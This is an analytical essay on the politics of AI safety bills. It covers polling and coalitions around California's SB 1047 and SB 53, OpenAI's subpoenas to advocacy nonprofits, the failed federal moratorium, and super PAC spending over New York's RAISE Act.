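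The AI Policy Institute gave respondents both sides' arguments. In July, the case for the bill mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the case against it included "red tape" and a complaint that supporters were "fear mongering". The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) records that 59% supported the legislation at the start of the interview, but later in the same interview only 47% of the same respondents wanted their own legislators to vote for it, and 15% were opposed. The share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%.

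The institute also used its polls to lobby. In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, released in August, Colson cited an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood before technology companies changed it. The release reported that 56% of voters wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, a proposed agency, though most of them had presumably only just heard of it. Wiener removed the division from the bill ten days after the release.

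### The wording both sides agreed on

The September poll is the best of the group because Colson and Ball wrote the questions together. Respondents first read an opponents' argument that Ball took seriously, that the bill could cause "centralization of power within the AI industry" by harming open-source AI. The supporters' argument was again about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports majorities for the bill among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%).

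That 37-point lead fell to 15 points when the interviewers named prominent people on each side and gave a new set of arguments, including the risk to start-ups, with 48% siding with supporters and 33% with critics. Agreement was 18 points lower than in the first question among Democrats, but only six points lower among Republicans. The named critics included Nancy Pelosi and the named supporters included Elon Musk, so some Democrats may have followed their party. However, the arguments changed along with the names, and the poll cannot separate the two effects. The open-source argument, which matters a great deal to programmers, may also have persuaded the general public less than the Chamber's warning about jobs.

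Most people have no opinion about a state bill on AI models until someone describes it, and then they largely judge the description. A poll can still show whether they dislike the idea once they hear it. Californians did not dislike SB 1047 as long as the pollster told them what it was for, and a majority still supported it after hearing an objection that a critic had helped write. Advertising by the sponsors can hardly explain that reaction, since the Action Fund spent almost nothing on it. But the polls do not show that the public had asked for the bill or cared much about it. In July, 47% said their representative's support for it would make no difference to their vote. The sponsors went too far after the veto when they listed "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition.

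None of these pollsters worked for a neutral client. In an appeal for its 2026 budget, the AI Policy Institute reported about $2.3 million in charitable funding over the previous 12 months. It listed $1.635 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, and also mentioned individual donors. The institute has since relied on the same source of money as the Action Fund, though those figures do not cover 2024. The institute also had allies in the campaign at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) published the July results for a group that openly backed the bill.

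### Researchers, employees and Elon Musk

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill early. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, written in the spring, quotes Hinton asking for "legislation with real teeth". In August the two wrote to the state's leaders with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. The four conceded that the nature and timing of the dangers were uncertain. They replied to investors who called the risks science fiction that, in that case, companies should have no trouble accepting responsibility for them. A week later Bengio (2024) answered Fei-Fei Li's Fortune article in the same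 magazine.

Some of these men had ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had funded Russell's research centre since 2016 and gave Bengio's institute in Montreal a grant for safety research in 2017. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The sponsors also helped with publicity. The campaign's website carried the professors' letter, and reporters could arrange interviews with three of the four through an address at the Center. But it seems unlikely that the money produced their opinions. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, months before the bill existed, and both he and Bengio could get public attention without a foundation's help.

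Support from the AI companies' own employees is better evidence still. In September, around 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a San Francisco Standard count of 37 signatories who still worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These 37 were a tiny part of their companies' staff, and they had something to gain, because the bill protected employees who reported dangers. The Anthropic signatories are less clear evidence, because Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz had both invested in the company and its management had decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

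Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August. Dan Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI, wrote in TIME that he and Musk had discussed it a few days earlier, so in this case a sponsor probably did recruit the endorser. But a grant could not have bought Musk's support, and he had warned about AI for at least a decade. He had called Wiener an "utter scumbag", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, so he was not doing the senator a favour either. Musk might have welcomed rules that slowed OpenAI down, but xAI would have had to follow them too.

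### Actors and unions

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her each wrote to Newsom in September, and The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published the letters. More than 125 Hollywood figures, including the union's president, Fran Drescher, and 12 members of its national board, sent their own letter on 24 September. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, SAG-AFTRA was then tracking 18 other AI bills, mostly on issues such as digital copies of performers, and had never before backed one that did not directly concern its industry.

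Ball criticized this support in a passage that Scott Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI", and that some even dismissed the possibility. He thought they disliked technology, especially AI, and would back anything that "hurts AI". He warned the safety movement against an "unholy alliance" with unions and anti-misinformation campaigners.

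The comedian Adam Conover fits that description fairly well. In a video supporting the bill, he called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but said that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Other actors do not fit it. The television actor Jason George, a member of the union's board, compared Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer and told The Verge, "I'm not afraid of AI". The Hollywood letter cited biological weapons and cyberattacks and said the bill was "about protecting everyone". An anonymous source who was in touch with the signatories and plainly on their side told The Verge that one of them had written the letter and that many had read the whole bill.

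If Ball was right about most of the actors, then a sponsor, Encode Justice, had organised their support, and legislators should not have taken their signatures as expert opinion about catastrophe. But people who reject the network's central belief can hardly be members of its cult. They had their own reasons for wanting AI companies under control, and Encode Justice recruited them much as corporate campaigns recruit willing citizens. Ball's objection therefore supports the claim of coordination but weakens the claim that only a few believers wanted the bill. The sponsors welcomed such allies. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told KQED that people did not need to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible to support the bill.

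Tallinn, one of the sponsors' donors, gave a grant to Joseph Gordon-Levitt's company in Hollywood. A statement by Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also named the service workers' union SEIU, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Unions are funded mainly by their members' dues, and there is no sign that Tallinn or Open Philanthropy paid these ones. The sponsors may well have approached them, as sponsors of California bills usually do. The same statement cited over 4,000 calls to Newsom's office and 7,000 signatures on a petition by Accountable Tech, a group critical of the large technology companies. Those numbers show an organised campaign with some real supporters, but they are small for a state of about 39 million people.

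### Opponents outside the industry

The opposition also extended beyond its main funders. CalChamber (2024) cited a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, listed individual critics, including the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope, the genomics researcher Ruxandra Teslo and Jeremy Howard, who had co-founded an AI company. Free-market think tanks objected on principle, though not always accurately. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* claimed that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused", similar to a claim that Andreessen Horowitz had dropped by August.

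Industry groups promoted these critics much as the sponsors promoted the actors. Some of the politicians also had financial ties to the industry. Lovely counted about $4.2 million in career contributions to Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna from AI companies, AI investors and other software firms, including those firms' employees. Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million of stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to her disclosure for 2023. Much of this comes with representing the Bay Area, and these ties do not explain why university researchers with no such holdings agreed with the politicians.

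### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned" but gave three main objections. He said that because it covered only the most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also said it applied strict rules to even basic uses of a large model, ignoring whether the system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do and how they were likely to develop.

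Newsom's veto message did not include the claim that a small network had manufactured the bill, and it did not mention effective altruists, donors, the sponsors or doubts about the bill's public support. He also rejected the view behind much of that claim, writing that he disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought California might have to act alone.

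Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that Newsom's office had not raised these points while there was time to amend it. Alexander wrote that perhaps nobody actually held Newsom's view about smaller models. That is too strong, since Lofgren and others had argued for dealing with present harms, many of which come from ordinary systems. But the most influential opponents had not asked for a bill that covered more companies.

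Newsom had sounded more like those opponents in mid-September, when he discussed the bill on stage with Marc Benioff, founder of the software company Salesforce. He worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and said of California's position in AI, "I want to maintain our dominance". His veto message does not mention open source, the subject of the investors' best argument.

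Supporters of the bill blamed Newsom's donors for the veto. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* singled out the investor Ron Conway. Alexander reported that Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner in breach of his own pandemic rules, which helped set off the recall. KQED described the veto as another win for large technology companies, which had spent a year lobbying alongside the Chamber.

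These accounts are good evidence of access, but none shows that Conway or Kinney changed Newsom's mind. Conway had also supported Wiener. Newsom had donors who wanted the bill signed, too, including the director J.J. Abrams, who signed the Hollywood letter and had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. If Newsom was repaying supporters, he could not have satisfied all of them. He had just signed two bills on digital replicas that SAG-AFTRA wanted, and some of the celebrities suspected that he had done so to make a veto easier to accept.

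On the day of the veto, Newsom announced the group of experts whose report later led to SB 53. Fortune reported that Li would lead the group. She had opposed the bill, and her company had money from Andreessen Horowitz, so to the bill's supporters the choice looked like a reward for the investors. But the group recommended that the state require more openness from the largest developers.

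## 2025: SB 53 and OpenAI's subpoenas to its supporters

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was harder to blame on a small network, because much of it came from experts whom Governor Newsom had chosen. But by August 2025, while the legislature was still debating the bill, OpenAI was using a lawsuit to find out who was behind its critics. It subpoenaed documents from one of the bill's sponsors and several other nonprofits. OpenAI suspected Elon Musk, a business rival, more than it suspected effective altruists.

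### A bill with a different origin

The sponsors of SB 1047 had worked out most of that bill's details themselves. For SB 53, Wiener could draw on the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Center for AI Safety, the experts' near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. All three ended up in the law. Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the expert group, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so critics could hardly count her as part of the network that wrote it.

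The experts did not write SB 53. Wiener had introduced it before they finished their work, and he could choose which of their recommendations to use.

Opponents also influenced the bill's text. Wiener narrowed it in more than a dozen ways to meet their concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. By September the supporters included unions, civil society groups and Anthropic. Two business groups still opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

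The sponsors had also changed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the main target of the accusation about funding in 2024, was no longer a sponsor. The Secure AI Project had joined, and little public information was available about its donors.

Encode was still a sponsor, and had by then received $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The second grant was large for a group with three full-time employees. The claim that donors worried about catastrophe were funding a sponsor was therefore true of Encode. Both donors had published their grants before OpenAI asked about Encode's funding.

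### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the company. A court filing later showed he had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the bid. Meta told the court it had not joined the bid and called OpenAI's request for Meta's documents "overly burdensome" (Fortune, 2025).

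OpenAI countersued Musk on 9 April (OpenAI, 2025), accusing him of a years-long campaign of harassment, in court and in the media, to help his own company, xAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim proceed in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025). The claim gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask outsiders about Musk, because if he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, the payments would have been evidence of the campaign.

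But many people who had no help from Musk opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups. Encode supported some of Musk's arguments in an amicus brief, a filing in which an outsider gives a court its view of a case. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI and organised an open letter that more than 10,000 people signed.

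OpenAI's first known target was the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which supported a state bill that could have hindered the company's restructuring. According to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), which summarised a Politico report, OpenAI tried to subpoena the coalition, then complained to California's political ethics agency in July that the coalition had broken lobbying law and was hiding ties to Musk. This accusation did not concern SB 53, but it was OpenAI's most serious, because a group that lobbies while hiding a rich backer comes close to astroturfing in the strict sense.

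### What OpenAI asked for

On the evening of 19 August, a process server knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma while he was travelling. He received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the Midas Project. Field (2025) reported the details for The Verge in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The same month, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin had worked on SB 1047 for the Action Fund and was now general counsel of Encode, which also received a subpoena.

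OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later posted the requests to Encode. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had received money from Tallinn and was harshly critical of OpenAI, reproduced them in full in *OpenAI #15*. There were nine:

| Documents OpenAI wanted | Whose involvement |
|---|---|
| The founding of Encode | Musk and his associates |
| Coordination on Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg |
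| Messages about OpenAI or the lawsuit | The same |
| Gifts, grants, loans or investments | Musk and his associates |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Anyone |
| OpenAI's governance and structure, and any change to them | Anyone |
| SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Anyone, including Musk |
| An open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Musk and his associates |
| The February bid, or any other bid for OpenAI | Anyone |

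Even Mowshowitz thought the request about Musk's gifts was reasonably well drawn. But the requests about funders, governance and SB 53 would have applied even if Encode had never had contact with Musk. None of the nine requests mentioned effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, although a full list of Encode's funders would have included any with ties to either.

*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. Field's article names seven: Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was subpoenaed personally in August, and the institute received its own subpoena on 2 October.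 OpenAI reportedly wanted everything from LASST about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year earlier, and about AB 501, a bill that might have barred OpenAI's restructuring.

The other two sponsors of SB 53 are not on that list. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, noticed that the subpoenaed groups he knew of had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of them, but the pattern suggests that OpenAI chose its targets because they opposed the restructuring, and asked Encode about SB 53 because Encode had worked on it. Calvin, by contrast, believed his group's work on the bill was one reason for the subpoena itself.

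### The argument in October

The San Francisco Standard first reported the subpoenas in September. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary presented them as a search for conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin told the Standard that OpenAI found it hard to believe that Encode's people "just, like, actually care about this". The public then knew mainly about the questions on Musk and Zuckerberg.

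Calvin published the request about SB 53 on 10 October, eleven days after Newsom signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had waited to keep the negotiations from becoming a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53. He added that the request might have been in good faith if OpenAI had asked only about Encode's funders and Musk, but it had also demanded his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

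Kwon replied the same day. He said that Encode had been among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk, that it had not fully disclosed its funding, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He argued that anyone who gets involved in a lawsuit can expect a subpoena, and that a subpoena is a request for facts, not an accusation. He also said that the law firm's usual vendor had sent the deputy and called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

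When readers pointed to the words "all documents" in the request about SB 53, Kwon answered that lawyers on both sides normally start with broad language and negotiate it down. Subpoenas often work that way, but his answer does not explain this request, because Musk appears in it only as one example of what OpenAI wanted. Jeremy Howard, who had opposed SB 1047, told Kwon that the text did not support his account.

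Kwon's account also fits Encode better than it fits the other groups. Page pointed out that the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed no brief in Musk's case. Kwon said that these groups had run campaigns "backing his opposition" to the restructuring, and that the Midas Project had recently sprung up. By that standard, almost anyone who criticised the restructuring could have been working for Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with him, but OpenAI subpoenaed it anyway.

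Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. Ars Technica's *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reported that the group had also said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Johnston objected that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of them had talked to him in confidence.

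Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after it failed to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Achiam agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company, but he thought OpenAI could fight Musk using information that was already public, and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He did not include his views on SB 53.

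Two observers with less at stake also doubted that this was routine. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that it was "really hard" to see how the nonprofits' funding mattered to the case. He thought such demands might be appropriate in a fight between two giant companies but were oppressive for small groups, which would have to pay lawyers whether they complied or resisted. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had covered similar cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. That is plausible, and no document has emerged showing that anyone at OpenAI set out to frighten the sponsors, but Kwon did not offer that explanation and instead defended the requests as normal.

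### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. The Assembly committee's summary does not list the company among the bill's opponents. But during the negotiations OpenAI had written to Newsom's office, urging California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had done both, so the change could have freed it from most of the law. Calvin therefore had good reason to treat OpenAI as an opponent, though it was not formally one.

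Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53 and that the final version offered a clearer path to federal standards. The law lets the state defer to federal rules on reporting incidents if they are at least as strict, but OpenAI had requested far more than that.

### What the subpoenas produced

The court began limiting OpenAI's inquiries before most people had heard of them. In August a judge who had allowed questions about Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" (evidence-gathering) that OpenAI was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into the bid and any role Meta had in it, ruling that it had to wait. That undercut several of the nine requests. No judge seems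 to have ruled on whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper or abusive.

Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon, however, said lawyers for both sides had dealt with each other civilly, and that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to respond about the rest. Discovery had closed by then, and Kwon said most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

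OpenAI has not publicly produced evidence that Musk paid for Encode's work on SB 53 or for the Midas Project's campaign. Musk is linked to Encode through the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from him in 2015 and gave Encode $250,000 ten years later. The link is weak because the institute received a far larger gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin in between.

The answer to OpenAI's broader question, whether any backers had a stake in a competitor, is yes. Tallinn, one of Encode's donors, had also invested in Anthropic. That is a real but small conflict of interest, and OpenAI could have found it on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website without a subpoena. It supports the claim that donors with a financial interest funded a sponsor of the bill, but the subpoenas added no evidence for that claim.

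The subpoenas also added little evidence of coordination. Encode had worked on one open letter with the Midas Project and another with LASST, but the groups did so under their own names. OpenAI found no invented supporters or hidden funder to back the claim that support for SB 53 was manufactured. It also found no money from Musk, but some donors may remain unknown because Encode refused to provide a full list. It is fair to ask who funds a bill's sponsor, but a rival in a lawsuit is a poor choice to collect that information, especially when the same files name its own former employees.

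The recipients bore most of the costs of the subpoenas. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the same month the subpoenas became a national story and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, attacked Anthropic. It continued to pursue Musk, and in April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to stop the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez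 Rogers accepted the verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Some nonprofit leaders remained uneasy about the company, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* gives the subpoenas as one reason.

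## 2025: The federal moratorium, the RAISE Act and election money

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, including SB 53, which California was still debating. The Senate removed this moratorium in July, so California and New York could continue with their bills. Some of the industry's richest investors then funded a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its first target was one of the two legislators behind New York's RAISE Act.

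### The moratorium and its opponents

Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies could not work under 50 different sets of rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also wanted it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made it a condition of funding. Under his committee's text of 5 June, states would have had to suspend their AI rules to get a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws, with nearly 1,000 more proposed.

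The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists among them legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The Teamsters union, child-safety campaigners such as Common Sense Media, and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon also opposed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene warned that she would vote against the budget bill if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

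The Markup (2025) reported that the Republicans who broke with their party talked about realistic fake videos, jobs and states' rights. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee feared the moratorium would threaten state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some of those laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers". Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. In the early hours of 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

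That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had no reason to keep backing it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The letters from governors and attorneys general are better evidence of opposition because their signers took a position while the outcome was still uncertain.

Encode and other AI safety groups campaigned against the moratorium, and they may have helped some of the opponents find one another. But attorneys general had a direct reason to object, since the measure would have stopped them enforcing their own states' laws. Most of the opponents also named the same harms that Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had accused the network in 2023 of crowding out. The episode is strong evidence that many people had their own reasons for wanting states to be able to regulate AI. It is weaker evidence of independent support for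 bills like SB 53, since a governor who wants to ban fake videos may have no view on how a developer should test a frontier model.

Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of his deal. He said those who hated the moratorium included China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. He did not mention effective altruists or the 17 governors from his own party. Sacks had criticised "AI doomers", but the White House did not make its full case against the network until October.

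### Cruz's letter about a British centre

Seven months before the vote, Cruz had targeted part of the network because it was foreign. On 21 November 2024 he wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit. GovAI began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy has been one of its main funders. Cruz wanted the Justice Department to find out whether GovAI and other European groups had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which, as FedScoop explains, requires certain foreign organisations to disclose information about their political work in the United States.

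The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists GovAI's activities: co-hosting a conference on AI policy in San Francisco, lobbying lawmakers and officials, sending comments to federal agencies and speaking at one of the Senate's AI forums. In his letter, Cruz objected to enforceable global standards that would "empower unelected bureaucrats" to oversee AI development. GovAI said it was aware of his request to the department.

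If GovAI was required to register and did not, it broke the law, and Cruz was entitled to ask. But nothing on his list was secret. GovAI had spoken and filed comments under its own name, and the letter's footnotes cite its annual report. Cruz raised a question about registration and foreign influence, but offered no evidence that anyone invented support for a bill. No prosecution seems to have followed.

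### How the RAISE Act came about

Alex Bores, a Manhattan assemblyman and former computer engineer, introduced the RAISE Act with Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the three sponsors of California's SB 53, also supported the New York bill. The claim that some of the bill's supporters received money from donors worried about catastrophe is therefore about as strong in New York as in California. But California's public record usually names the outside groups behind a bill and New York's does not, so there is less evidence about who supplied the RAISE Act's wording.

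Bores said he consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and other large companies while drafting and revising the RAISE Act, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. He dropped a requirement for outside safety audits because, he said, the companies refused to accept it. The bill was therefore already weaker than his first draft when it reached Governor Hochul, who weakened it further before signing it.

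Opponents mostly attacked the act for its likely effects. The leaders of the new super PAC, Leading the Future, called it "a clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI (Newsio, 2025). Bores and Gounardes replied that they had written it to avoid stifling innovation. The bill's author had gone through drafts with AI companies, so "uninformed" is an odd description, although a legislator can consult companies and still write a bad law. The super PAC's leaders also told TechCrunch that Bores's legislation was ideological, which is closer to the earlier claim that a small effective-altruist network was behind AI safety bills.

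### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Its leaders, the political strategists Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the Wall Street Journal that there was "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", and presented their own group as the "counterforce", according to Fortune (2025). Opponents of SB 1047 had described much the same people as a handful of think tanks. Both descriptions can be true, since a small group can have a lot of money, but critics could not consistently claim both that hardly anyone wanted these laws and that a vast force was behind them.

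The opposing network also had very few donors. Federal filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show that the network's main committee raised $75.1 million, nearly all of it from three households. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network also has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. Ron Conway, the investor whom supporters of SB 1047 blamed for its veto, gave $500,000 to Think Big.

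Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filings account for little more than half of that. The rest may be pledges or money for the network's advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

In November 2025 the group announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. One of its first advertisements, which had little to do with the RAISE Act, attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir while it had contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, according to The Verge Today. Bores said that he had left because of that work and sent the group a legal demand to stop. He called it "ironic" that a Palantir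 billionaire was attacking him for working there, referring to Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and one of the network's donors.

Leading the Future said it supported regulating AI as long as Congress took the lead. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, that Bores thought the group was using him to frighten other legislators. His reading seems fair, since super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024 and shared a strategist with Leading the Future. By the primary, Leading the Future had spent about $8.2 million against him in a single House race.

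### The money behind Bores

When Bores's own backers started to spend, Leading the Future criticized them. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), published on the day of the primary, quoted the group's description of them as "5 dark-money super PACs". Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. Super PACs have to name their donors, but they can take money from nonprofits that keep their own donors private, as the biggest committee backing Bores had done.

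This was Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of a network called Public First. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network's central nonprofit, Public First Action, in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. This condition matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit with $40 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

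Some of the money for Bores came from people familiar to critics of the AI bills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and four of the company's staff gave a total of about $2.1 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* linked other named donors to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. Effective altruists also publicly urged one another to give directly to Bores's campaign. Other committees backed him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, promised $3.5 million.

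Fortune (2026) put the final totals at $19 million from the safety side and $8 million from Leading the Future. The safety groups were well funded, at least in this race. In 2024 the sponsor of SB 1047 had spent about half a million dollars on lobbying in a year.

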